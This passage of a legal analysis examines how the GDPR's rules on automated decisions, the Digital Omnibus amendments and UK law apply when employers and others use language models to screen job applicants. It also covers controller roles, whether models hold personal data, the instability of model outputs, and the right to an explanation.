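Someone whom X rejects therefore has to turn to X. Most commercial arrangements are less simple than this example, since a screening product usually runs on the vendor's servers and sends each application to the model provider. The vendor is then normally the employer's processor, and the provider is a further processor that the vendor has engaged, but the employer is still responsible for the rejection.

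According to the EDPB's consultation draft of *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a developer that hires another company to collect training data from the web will generally be the controller. An applicant whose old blog posts ended up in the training data can complain to the provider, but the complaint will not get her application reconsidered.

### Business contracts and consumer chat

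The standard business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google treat the customer as controller and the company as processor, and by default the companies do not train their models on the customer's content. These terms fit the facts of cases A to C, where the employer picks the purpose, supplies the applications and can stop at any time.

In consumer chat, by contrast, the provider is a controller because it runs the service for its own purposes and decides how long to keep conversations, whether to train on them and which ones to check for signs of danger. It is also a controller when it suspends a user's account.

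A contract cannot turn a controller into a processor. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor that starts to determine the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. A provider that ranks job applications for an employer would therefore become a controller if it used them to train its next model. Monitoring for misuse is harder to classify. A provider that keeps business customers' requests for a few weeks to look for abuse does so partly to protect itself, so it may well be a controller for the monitoring while remaining a processor for the ranking.

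Some employers remove names from applications before sending them to a model, but this does not change the provider's role. In July 2026 the EDPB adopted draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), under which the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. But an organisation that processes data on another's behalf has to adopt that party's perspective, as Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) explains. If the employer can match candidate number 212 to a name, the application is personal data for the provider too.

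Responsibility is hardest to sort out when employees use personal chatbot accounts for work, which is probably common. Suppose a recruiter pastes forty applications into a chatbot through her own consumer account and asks for the best five. The employer remains responsible for the selection, since she is doing its work. The provider is a controller for whatever it does with the chat. Because nobody signed a processing contract, the employer has in effect passed its applicants' data to an outside company with no agreed limits on their use. The only record of the ranking may be in the recruiter's private account.

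| Situation | Provider's usual role | Who answers for the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employer screens applicants under a business contract | Processor | Employer |
| Recruiter uses a private consumer account for work | Controller for its own use of the chat | Employer |
| Applicant asks a chatbot whether to apply (case D) | Controller | Usually nobody, since there is no decision |
| Provider closes a user's account | Controller | Provider |

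### Whether the provider makes the decision

SCHUFA collected data about OQ for its own business, chose the factors and their weights, and sold the results to many lenders, so it did not fit the role of a processor. By contrast, when an employer uses a model under a business contract, the employer supplies the data and the question, and the provider supplies only the method. Even if a court treats the model's score as a decision, it must still determine whose decision it is.

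The case against the provider starts from how the SCHUFA judgment treated the company that produced the score. The law firm Bristows concludes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the judgment could in principle reach any service provider whose customer draws strongly on its automated output when entering, performing or ending a contract with someone. A model provider fits that description. Its training choices also determine how the model treats a career break or a foreign degree, and an employer using the model did not make those choices and probably does not know about them. Paulina Jo Pesch, a law professor in Erlangen, argues in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* (2025) that provider and user may be jointly responsible for the user's processing, because providers shape outputs considerably through system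 design and the choice of training data, while users often have little insight into either.

Joint responsibility would help an applicant, because under Article 26 she could exercise her rights against either the provider or the deployer. The provider could be jointly responsible even if it never saw her file. In 2018 the CJEU held that the Jehovah's Witnesses community in Finland was jointly responsible with its members for the notes they took while preaching from door to door, even if the community had no access to the notes.

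But the community had organised and encouraged the preaching, whereas the provider of a general-purpose model does not organise an employer's recruitment. The CJEU also looks at each operation separately. In *Fashion ID* (2019), it held that a shop which put Facebook's "Like" button on its website was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending them to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards. By the same reasoning, a provider can be fully responsible for training a model without being responsible for an employer's decision to rank people with it. A firm that sold a bank scoring software to run on the bank's own computers would not become a controller for every loan, although its formula determined them all, because it would not have decided why to score the applicants.

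The remedies also suggest that the deployer should answer. Article 22(3) requires human intervention "on the part of the controller", and a provider has no staff who know the vacancy or could offer the applicant an interview. To answer her, the provider would have to start reading its customers' confidential files.

The provider of a general-purpose model under an ordinary business contract probably does not make the decision, though no court or supervisory authority appears to have ruled on this. A vendor between the provider and the employer faces more legal risk. If it keeps a database of candidates, scores each one by its own criteria and sells the scores to dozens of employers, it has its own data, method and purpose, and its position is close to SCHUFA's. If it only hosts a tool in which each employer sets the criteria, it is much more like a processor.

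### The missing information

The CJEU held SCHUFA responsible partly because nobody else could explain the score. When an employer uses a language model to screen applicants, neither the employer nor the model's provider can explain the output alone. The employer has the applicant's file but cannot say why the model wrote "do not invite". The provider knows the model but does not know about the vacancy or the applicant.

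This is a weaker argument for treating the provider as a controller than it was in SCHUFA, because SCHUFA had the list of factors and weights and refused to hand it over. A provider has no such list for a particular applicant. Making it a controller would let her question a second company, but might not get her a better answer. She would gain more if the two companies combined what they know, and the GDPR already obliges a processor to help the controller respond to people's requests. The employer could ask the provider to rerun her application without the career break, or do so itself, which only requires access to the same version of the model.

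An example from the EDPS shows that a deployer can sometimes fix a false output on its own. An employee complains that a personnel chatbot gives false information about her employment history. The institution finds no such error in its databases, cannot trace the source and tells her that it cannot correct anything. She then sends the full conversation, including her prompts, which lets the institution reproduce the problem and add an instruction that stops the chatbot from repeating the falsehood, though it never finds the source. This works only for someone who has seen the output, and a rejected applicant usually has not.

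### Private users

The GDPR does not apply to a person who processes data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". The preamble describes this as activity unconnected to professional or commercial work, and gives private correspondence and keeping addresses as examples. The CJEU reads the exemption narrowly. In *Ryneš* (2014), it held that a home-owner's security camera fell outside the exemption because it also filmed the public footpath.

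Suppose a landlord with one flat to let pastes three applicants' payslips and bank statements into a chatbot and asks who is most likely to pay the rent. Letting a flat for money is a commercial activity, so the household exemption probably does not protect him. He is then a controller with the same duties as a large housing company. If he offers the flat to whoever the chatbot names without considering the others, the two rejected applicants can argue from SCHUFA that the ranking was an automated decision. In practice, they and the supervisory authority are unlikely to learn about the chat unless he mentions it. If a person takes a lodger into her own home, a court could decide either way on whether the exemption applies.

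The household exemption covers a man who pastes a year of his sister's messages into a chatbot, asks whether she would repay a loan, and refuses her because of the answer. She may lose her chance to pay off a debt, but the GDPR gives her no right to have him tell her about the assessment or reconsider. Few people would want a law that gave her such a right, since she would have had no claim if he had asked a friend instead.

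The provider does not share the brother's exemption. According to its preamble, the GDPR still applies to companies that supply the means for private processing. Because the provider of a consumer chatbot is a controller, it cannot raise the strongest objection from the business cases, that it merely processes data for someone else. The sister could argue that a controller produced an evaluation of her and that her brother drew strongly on it, which seems very similar to SCHUFA.

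The argument still seems likely to fail. SCHUFA calculated scores to sell them to lenders, while the provider did not know that a loan was at stake until the brother typed his question. The EDPS suggests in a footnote that responsibility for an output depends on where its content comes from. The user may be responsible if the personal data in the output are inferences from what the user typed, and the provider is responsible if they come from the training data. That division works for the institutions the EDPS wrote it for, but it may leave the sister with no one to hold responsible, because the inference came from her brother's prompt and the GDPR does not bind him.

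### Whether the model itself contains personal data

If the chatbot had used its training data to describe the sister, she would have a claim about the model as well as about the chat. The supervisory authorities have disagreed since 2024 about whether a trained model contains personal data.

In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) took the clearest position against the view that a language model itself contains personal data. The software splits the name "Mia Müller" into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" and converts them to numbers. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to capture patterns, such as "ller" following "Mü" more often than "he" does (which would make *Mühe*, German for "effort"). The authority argued that the parameters therefore record patterns of language, not facts about a particular Mia Müller. It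 contrasted them with a vehicle identification number, which is meant to identify one car and so, indirectly, its owner.

Researchers have extracted personal data from models. Such attacks take expertise and access to the original training data to check the results, so the authority considered them a disproportionate effort and possibly illegal. It concluded that storing a model on a company's server is not processing of personal data, and that people's rights apply to a system's input and output but cannot apply to the model itself. It also concluded that a company that uses a model is not affected if the developer trained it unlawfully.

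The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejected the general claim five months later. Information can relate to a person even when it is encoded so that the connection is not immediately obvious, and personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. The EDPB therefore wants authorities to decide case by case. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting the data and the likelihood of obtaining them through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. Authorities must assess both likelihoods by considering all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. A model built to answer questions about specific people from its training data can never be considered anonymous.

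The condition about queries weakens Hamburg's position most, since it does not require an attack. Pesch observes that chatbot users can obtain training data with a simple question such as "Who is ...?". She considers publicly available general-purpose models to be personal data, as does *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025). Hamburg seems to have changed its view too. In *AI hot mess*, Pesch cites two people who were present at a May 2025 court hearing in Cologne about Meta's plan to train on Facebook and Instagram posts, and reports that Hamburg's commissioner abandoned the 2024 view there. A few days later, the authority told users in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (HmbBfDI, 2025) that training data are "irrevocably incorporated" into models, but it did not announce any change of legal view.

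Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI, considers complete anonymisation of AI models "generally not reliably possible", according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. But the law is still unsettled, and *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) finds that existing frameworks do not directly establish how to classify information held in a model's parameters.

The rights on automated decisions depend little on this dispute, because Article 22 regulates decisions based on processing, whether or not the model had already stored anything about the person. Even on Hamburg's 2024 view, the applicant's letter is personal data when the employer sends it to the model, and so is the verdict the model returns. The EDPB's opinion notes that operations with AI models may fall under Article 22 but does not analyse the article.

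Most applicants also leave little trace in a model. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tested what 15 language models had memorised about 200 people and found that memorisation increased with a person's presence on the web and with the size of the model. A warehouse worker with no public profile therefore has little reason to worry about the parameters, but a local politician who applies for a job has more, because the model may add a partly memorised scandal to its summary of her CV. Even then, her best option is to challenge the summary, which the employer can correct or discard.

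The dispute does affect what a deployer must check. If a model retains personal data, the EDPB expects the deployer to assess whether the developer obtained those data lawfully, in a level of detail that depends on the risks of the use. On Hamburg's earlier view, the employer would not need to make this assessment.

### What the providers' terms require

Providers also restrict by contract the use of their models for consequential decisions. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including employment, housing, education, credit, insurance, medicine and essential government services. Google's December 2024 prohibited-use policy for generative AI bars automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in fields such as employment, finance and social welfare unless a human supervises them.

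Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 also covers advice and recommendations. In fields such as hiring, lending, insurance and law, it requires a qualified professional to review the output before anyone acts on it or passes it on. The requirement applies to consumer-facing uses but not to dealings between businesses. It is unclear whether the requirement covers an applicant who receives only a rejection and never sees the model's output. The companies revise these policies fairly often, so customers have to check the version in force.

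These terms are stricter than the GDPR in one way. An employer that relies on an applicant's explicit consent may be allowed to run case A under Article 22 but would still breach OpenAI's policy. The employer's obvious fix is to have a recruiter approve each rejection, which turns case A into case B. If the recruiter's review is meaningful, the provider's contract has in effect removed the applicant's Article 22 safeguards.

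The terms are looser in another way, because none of the three companies sets a standard for how thorough the review must be. "Supervision" in Google's policy could mean a manager watching only the overall figures, which falls short of the ICO's test. An employer could therefore comply with its provider's terms and still be making solely automated decisions.

Only the provider can enforce these terms, typically by suspending the customer's access. The applicant is not a party to the contract. A supervisory authority enforces the GDPR and cannot punish a breach of OpenAI's policy in itself, but it could use the policy as evidence that the employer knew of the risk.

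The provider is also badly placed to notice a breach. It receives the same request to score an application from one to ten in cases A and B, and it cannot see what the recruiter does with the score. It could audit its customers, but it has little commercial reason to. The provider is therefore unlikely to catch an employer that wants to reject people automatically, while a cautious employer will add a reviewer. The landlord with one flat accepted the same kind of terms when he opened his account, and has most likely never read them.

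## When automated decisions are allowed, and how to contest them

If the employer is responsible for the rejections in case A, Article 22 prohibits them unless the employer can show that it needs the automated decision for a contract, that a law authorises it, or that the applicant explicitly consented.

### Necessary for a contract

When the employer chooses whom to hire, it takes a step towards "entering into" an employment contract. The dispute is over whether the automated rejections are "necessary" for entering into it.

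The Working Party's guidelines interpret "necessary" strictly. An automated decision is not necessary if another effective and less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. In the guidelines' recruitment example, a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot practically find suitable candidates without first using a machine to filter out irrelevant applications. In case A there are 400 applications. A recruiter who spends five minutes on each needs about 33 hours, which is inconvenient but plainly possible. With 40,000 applications, she would need around two years.

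A large number of applications may not be enough on its own either. If the job requires a forklift licence, the employer can ask about it on the application form and reject everyone who answers no. That removes many irrelevant applications without a language model reading anyone's whole CV. The Working Party's example supports this kind of sifting much better than it supports using a model to grade motivation from a cover letter.

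The CJEU does not seem to have interpreted "necessary" in Article 22, but it has interpreted the same word in Article 6, which allows processing that is necessary for a contract. In its 2023 judgment about Meta, it required the processing to be objectively indispensable to the contract, with no workable, less intrusive alternative. In *Mousse* (2025), it applied that test to the French railway's ticket shop, which made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". The railway could address customers politely without knowing their title, so it did not need the information to sell a ticket.

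If the court reads Article 22 the same way, case A fails. But under a very strict reading, the exception would cover almost nothing, since a person could make nearly any decision with enough time and staff. The legislators presumably meant it to cover some decisions, such as an instant answer to an online loan application at midnight.

### Authorised by law, or by the applicant

The preamble gives monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as examples of what a law may authorise. An employer would need an EU or national law that permits automated rejection of job applicants and provides safeguards, and such laws are rare. A law that only mentions the technique may not be enough, as the Wiesbaden court's doubts about the German provision on credit scoring show.

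Public authorities have more room to automate decisions, though perhaps not with language models. Section 35a of Germany's administrative procedure act allows a fully automated administrative act only where a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Offices that want a language model usually want it for cases that need judgement, such as whether a late application was excusable. France's Conseil constitutionnel accepted automated administrative decisions in 2018, but not ones based solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the controller's control and approval. A language model with fixed parameters does not revise itself, but an office that always uses the provider's latest version may end up using a model that nobody there has approved.

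Adding a consent box to the application form probably won't give an employer valid consent. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and an applicant who must tick the box to apply has no real choice. The EDPB considers freely given consent unlikely when an employer asks current or future employees for it.

The employer could offer applicants a choice between the model and a recruiter, with the same deadline and no disadvantage for choosing the recruiter. That might work, but the employer would need enough recruiters for everyone who prefers one, which removes much of the reason for automating. It would also need explicit consent to any use of sensitive data in the decision.

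### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. It would have changed Article 22 in two ways.

The Commission replaced the right "not to be subject to" an automated decision with a statement that such decisions are permitted only in the three listed situations. This changes little for controllers, since the CJEU already treats the article as a prohibition with exceptions, but the text no longer describes the rule as the applicant's right.

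The other change, which would have mattered more in case A, would have applied the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The employer would no longer have to explain why a recruiter could not spend 33 hours reading. It could argue that selection is necessary because it must select someone before it can sign a contract, and that it may choose whether a person or a machine does the selecting. On that reading, the exception would cover almost any decision about whom to do business with, as long as the safeguards are in place.

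*The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, treats Article 22 as a key safeguard against harmful automated decisions and presents the proposal as weakening it. The EDPB and the EDPS adopted a joint opinion on the whole package in February 2026. Their most prominent objection was to a narrower definition of personal data. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, credits that objection with supporting the position that governments took.

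The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, dropped the changes to Article 22 from their first draft. EDRi welcomed this in March in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April, however, the Cypriot presidency of the Council reintroduced an amendment. According to its explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the new text preserves the GDPR's prohibition, its wording of the right and its three exceptions. The Commission's idea about necessity moved to recital 38 in the preamble, under which a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could also take it.

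The critics therefore won only part of the argument. The CJEU held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from a law's articles. But recital 38 contradicts nothing in Article 22, which leaves "necessary" undefined, so a court could well use the recital as a guide. It would defeat the argument that a decision is never necessary if a human could take it, but the applicant could still argue that 400 applications do not justify automation. From the other side of the debate, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects that the Council also moved its test for identifying people from the article on personal data into a recital.

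The next draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, requires "such processing" to be necessary for the contract, whereas the GDPR requires the decision to be necessary. Read literally, the article would make the employer justify the automation itself, which the recital is meant to avoid. This may just be loose drafting.

The May draft would also let developers and operators of AI systems process sensitive data that turn up incidentally, but its preamble excludes data collected through prompts while a system is in use. The exemption would therefore not cover sensitive data in a CV that an employer sends to a model. In any case, Article 22 would keep its own, narrower conditions for decisions based on sensitive data.

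Governments then took until the autumn to agree. Germany and seven other countries asked for more time in June, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*, and ambassadors discussed a compromise on 7 October without adopting it. They agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October, in document 14756/26 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). White's summary of the position covers personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, and does not list automated decisions among the changes. The privacy organisation noyb's protest, in *AI* (2026), concerns AI training. The spring compromise on Article 22 therefore probably survived, though its exact wording matters less until the other side in the negotiations has a text.

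Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. In March 2026 the heads of government called for agreement on all such packages before the end of the year, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Until the two institutions agree, the existing Article 22 applies to case A.

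### The British alternative

The United Kingdom has gone further than the Commission proposed. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. An organisation may now take most solely automated decisions without relying on an exception, provided it has safeguards in place.

Article 22A sets the test for meaningful human involvement and defines a decision as "significant" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Article 22B still prohibits automating significant decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data, unless there is explicit consent, or a contract or law requires the automation and there is also a substantial public interest. It also prohibits automating significant decisions on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes, such as preventing crime, for which the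 Act does not require organisations to carry out the usual balancing of interests.

Article 22C requires the controller to give people information about the automated decisions it has taken about them, and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant effect, and add to the safeguards.

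For case A, the British employer no longer has to show necessity and can rely on its ordinary legitimate interest in filling the post. But many of the 400 CVs will contain something about health, religion or union membership, and then the employer has to show that the rejection was not based even partly on it. An employer using a scorecard could point to the list of inputs, but one using a language model that read the whole CV would have to remove such details beforehand, or run the application with and without them and compare the results. An employer that does neither may, without noticing, fall under the prohibition again for many of its applicants. No court appears to have decided when a language model's output is "based" on a detail it was given.

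| Rules | Starting point | Case A with 400 applications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR today | Prohibition with three exceptions | Probably unlawful |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Permission in three situations | Probably lawful with safeguards |
| Council's draft, May 2026 | Prohibition with three exceptions, and a looser recital on necessity | Open to argument |
| UK law since February 2026 | Permission with safeguards | Lawful unless based on sensitive data |

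The British approach gives up a check that takes place before anyone is affected. An organisation can start using a badly designed screening system at once, and people can only complain afterwards. Protection therefore depends almost entirely on how good the safeguards are.

### What the safeguards require

Under Article 22(3), the applicant can obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR does not specify how these rights differ, but each gives her something the others do not.

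Human intervention means that somebody at the employer reopens the case. The reviewer needs the same authority and competence as one who acts before a decision, and the Working Party also expects the reviewer to assess anything new that the applicant provides. The right to express a point of view lets the applicant add information the model didn't have, for example that she spent the three-year gap in her CV caring for her father and running his business accounts. Contesting the decision means arguing that it was wrong, which is pointless unless the employer answers the argument. Kenyan law also lets a person ask for a new decision that is not fully automated.

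These rights are less useful when responses are slow. The GDPR gives controllers a month to respond to such a request, and two more if it is complex, by which time the employer may have hired someone. The EU's directive on platform work, which member states had to implement by 2 December 2026, entitles people who work through digital platforms to a written reply within two weeks when they ask for a review. Employers outside that directive could postpone job offers for at least a few days, until the period for complaints has passed.

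A person reviewing a language model's decision needs the application, the decision and the text that actually reached the model, because software that converts a two-column CV may scramble it or lose a page. She also needs the instruction given to the model. If it asks for "dynamic" candidates, the instruction itself may be at fault and affect every applicant. The employer should have kept the model's full output, version and settings, since otherwise nobody can establish later what produced the rejection. The reviewer also needs the advertised criteria so that she can spot any others the model applied, such as the local postcode that the agent inferred.

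A reviewer can check a model's stated reason, such as "lacks recent experience", against the CV, but that reason may not be what caused the model's verdict. How far an applicant can demand a better account depends on the right to an explanation.

### The same application, twenty times

Suppose the applicant with the career gap complains, and the employer investigates by sending her unchanged application to the same model, with the same instruction and settings, 20 times. The model rejects her 13 times and invites her seven times. (These numbers are invented.)

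The application and the instruction were identical each time, so the difference must come mostly from randomness in the model's answers, and the original rejection was partly luck. The model rejects this application an estimated 65% of the time, but with only 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 85%. Even one invitation among the 20 would have shown that the application and the instruction do not determine the outcome on their own.

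The rejection may still have been right despite the variation, because if she is a weak candidate, the seven invitations were the mistakes. The variation also does not show that the model penalised her gap. To test that, the employer would have to rerun the application without the gap, and because of the random variation it would need many more than 20 runs to detect a moderate effect.

Turning down the model's randomness does not solve the problem. The model might then reject her 20 times out of 20 because rejection is the slightly more likely answer each time, which makes the decision repeatable but no better founded. Writing "managed six people" instead of "led a team of six" might still change the decision. A fairer test also varies the wording and the order of the sections in ways that should make no difference. Even with the randomness left on, 20 rejections in 20 runs would still be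 compatible with an invitation in up to about 14% of runs.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) measured this kind of instability in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*. They took 500 questions from real court cases, each asking which of two parties should win, and put each one repeatedly to leading models of 2024 with randomness set to its minimum. Every model sometimes changed which party it favoured when asked the same question again. The disputes were deliberately hard and the models have since been replaced, so we can't infer from the study how often this would happen with job applications today. But it does show that minimising randomness, which is supposed to make answers repeatable, could fail to do so when a model had to decide between two parties.

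People make inconsistent decisions too, which is a good reason not to treat every variation in a model's decisions as unlawful. *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes an insurance company where the premiums that two underwriters set for the same case typically differed by 55%. A recruiter might also reject an application on Friday afternoon that she would have accepted on Tuesday morning. However, an employer can run the same letter through a model 20 times in minutes for very little money, and it can't test a recruiter this way because she would remember the letter. The GDPR's preamble expects controllers who profile people to minimise the risk of errors, so it is hard to defend an employer that knows the decision on an application is close to a coin toss and sends the rejection anyway.

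#### Why running it again is not a review

The employer might offer to run her application once more and accept the result. This gives her roughly a 35% chance of an invitation, the same as a less qualified applicant whose application the model treats the same way. It also rewards people for complaining, whether or not their complaint has merit.

Taking the majority of several runs gives a more stable result but does not help her. If the model rejects her 65% of the time, a majority of three runs rejects her about 72% of the time, and a majority of a hundred almost always does. Repetition reduces the randomness and leaves the model's tendency to reject her, which is what she is contesting. A reviewer could also abuse repetition by running the model up to twice and stopping as soon as one run confirms the rejection, which would happen 88% of the time.

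Article 22 entitles her to human intervention, and a person who only reruns the process has not considered her case. The employer also hasn't taken account of what she wrote about her father.

#### A fair reconsideration

A fair reconsideration of her case would go roughly as follows:

1. The employer keeps her place in the selection open while it looks at the complaint.
2. A recruiter who did not write the instruction reads her application and her new explanation, and judges them by the advertised criteria before she sees what the model wrote.
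3. She compares her view with the model's output, checks each factual claim against the CV and looks for criteria that the advertisement does not contain.
4. She compares the applicant with some of the people the model invited, because an application can meet every requirement and still be weaker than the others.
5. She decides, and gives the applicant reasons that respond to the points the applicant raised.

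The recruiter may still reject her, but a person will then have judged the application by known criteria, and the reasons should not rely on the 13 rejections. The order of the second and third steps matters because reviewers in the experiments on advice tended to move towards recommendations they had seen. The GDPR does not prescribe this procedure, and a court might accept less. But a review that skips the application or ignores her explanation would not meet the Working Party's standard.

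The 20 runs also give the employer reason to worry about the other 400. If the model's results varied this much for her, they probably varied as much for dozens of the others, most of whom will not complain.

### What a successful challenge changes

If a job applicant successfully contests an automated rejection, she gets an interview, but the other rejected applicants stay rejected and the model does not change. If the employer has already filled the post, she may get only an apology and a promise to consider her next time.

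A supervisory authority can do more, because it can examine the whole process. Article 58 of the GDPR lets it order a controller to bring its processing into line with the law, and restrict or ban the processing. In 2021, Italy's authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho, a food delivery company in the Glovo group, €2.6 million over the way its algorithms managed riders. It also ordered the company to let riders obtain human intervention and contest decisions, and to check that its rating and allocation of riders did not discriminate. Although that case did not involve a language model, a similar order in case A could require the employer to test the screening for instability, reopen all the rejections or stop using the model for this purpose.

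It is harder for an authority to order changes to the model itself. The EDPB accepts in its opinion on AI models that an authority may even order a developer to erase a model, but the opinion concerns models developed with unlawfully processed data. Marking down applicants for career gaps is a different fault, and the provider in case A is usually only the employer's processor. Authorities can give orders to processors too, but the GDPR's duty to build data protection into a system binds only controllers. The Council's May draft would extend that duty to processors for the services they offer. An authority could then plausibly require a provider that sells a model for screening people to let customers keep an unchanged version of it, so that they can reproduce a contested decision.

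## The right to an explanation, applied to a language model

The applicant in case A may contest her rejection, but she can hardly argue against a decision without knowing its reasons. The GDPR deals with this outside Article 22, in its rules on what controllers must tell people. Articles 13 and 14 oblige the employer to tell applicants in advance that it makes solely automated decisions. Article 15(1)(h) lets anyone ask later whether the employer made such a decision about them. In both situations the controller must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and the envisaged consequences of the processing. (South Africa's section 71 has a similar phrase, "underlying logic".)

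The GDPR uses the same words to describe the notice before an automated decision and the answer after it, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether a rejected person could expect more than the notice.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of automated decisions. When a controller collects someone's data, there is no decision yet, so the notice it gives can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 repeats the wording of the notice requirement, so they read it as requiring the same general description. The preamble mentions an explanation but is not binding. On this reading, the applicant would learn that a model screens applications and what it looks for, but not why it rejected her.

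Selbst and Powles replied in the same year that information is "meaningful" only if it helps the person use her rights. They also doubted that one can separate a system from its individual decisions. If a program always gives the same result for the same data, a person who knows its rule and her own data can work out why she got her result. This holds for a scorecard, but not for a language model that rejects the same application 13 times out of 20.

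*Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) also cites Edwards and Veale's warning that the search for a right to an explanation could produce a "transparency fallacy", in which people appear to have a remedy but get no real protection. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) points out that the SCHUFA judgment did not settle how much a controller must explain. The CJEU answered that question 14 months later.

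### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of her credit standing, relying on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog, CK's score was good, so the refusal was hard to understand.

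CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority. An Austrian court eventually found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR because it had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least had not adequately explained why it could not. The case that reached the CJEU was about enforcing that decision, which was the responsibility of the City of Vienna (Antunes, 2025, *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*). Vienna's administrative court needed to know exactly what the company had to disclose.

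The CJEU began with the word "meaningful", which has somewhat different senses in the various language versions, and treated these senses as complementary. It read "logic involved" broadly, as covering all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a machine uses personal data to reach a specific result. It then considered the GDPR's general rule that controllers must inform people concisely and in plain language. Finally, it considered the right's purpose, which is to let a person express her point of view and contest the decision under Article 22(3). To do that, she needs an explanation of the decision itself. Selbst and Powles had made a similar argument.

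The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used and how. A complex formula or an algorithm is not enough, because she could not understand it. A detailed description of every step is not enough either, because it is not concise.

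The judges also suggested one form the explanation might take, saying it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. Some commentators present this as a duty. For example, datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* lists the effects of varying the data among the things the controller must cover. The press release's wording is weaker, and Austria's data protection authority also treats this disclosure as optional.

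Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally excluded access to information if disclosure would endanger such a secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow a general exclusion of this kind. A controller that considers information secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person gets to see, and this may not include the formula.

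### Fines for unexplained refusals

Authorities fined companies for poor explanations before the judgment. In March 2022, the Swedish authority fined the payment company Klarna over its automated credit decisions. Klarna's privacy notice listed kinds of data, such as contact and financial information. As Mike describes the ruling, the notice should also have stated which circumstances always lead to a refusal. The Berlin authority fined a bank €300,000 in May 2023 over an automated rejection of a credit card application, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Fine Against Bank for Lack of Transparency About Automated Decision*.

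The Hamburg authority brought a similar case in 2025. A financial company's software had rejected several customers' online credit card applications despite their good credit ratings. When they asked why, the company gave answers too general to explain the refusals. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) puts the fine at €492,000. The company accepted it, and the authority reduced the amount considerably because the company had cooperated and improved its procedures.

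HmbBfDI's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025* (2026), divides the duty into two stages. When the company collects the data, it must explain the system's decision criteria in understandable terms. If a customer then asks, the company must also say which factors were decisive in that customer's case. The authority and the company worked out wording for refusals that customers can understand and that protects legitimate secrets. The report does not include this wording, which would have been the most useful part for other companies.

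Two weeks after the CJEU's judgment, Austria's Datenschutzbehörde (2025) warned the trade association for financial services in a circular that a generic description of the scoring method would probably not be enough, that the answer must relate to the individual case, and that violations could lead to fines. That September, the authority found that the credit agency KSV1870 had unlawfully used automated scoring that led an energy supplier to reject a customer. It ordered both companies to disclose information, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*.

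All of these cases concerned lending or credit checks, and none is known to have involved a language model. No authority or court appears to have said what a controller must disclose when a language model makes the decision.

### What the employer in case A can disclose

The duty to inform applicants in advance is harder to meet than it was for Klarna. If an ordinary program rejects everyone who leaves the forklift licence box on the form unticked, the employer can announce that rule. If the requirement appears only in a language model's instructions, the model may let some people through without a licence, and the announcement would be false. The employer can still truthfully list the criteria in its instructions and say that the model does not apply them uniformly. It could also test the model on sample applications first and report what usually leads to rejection.

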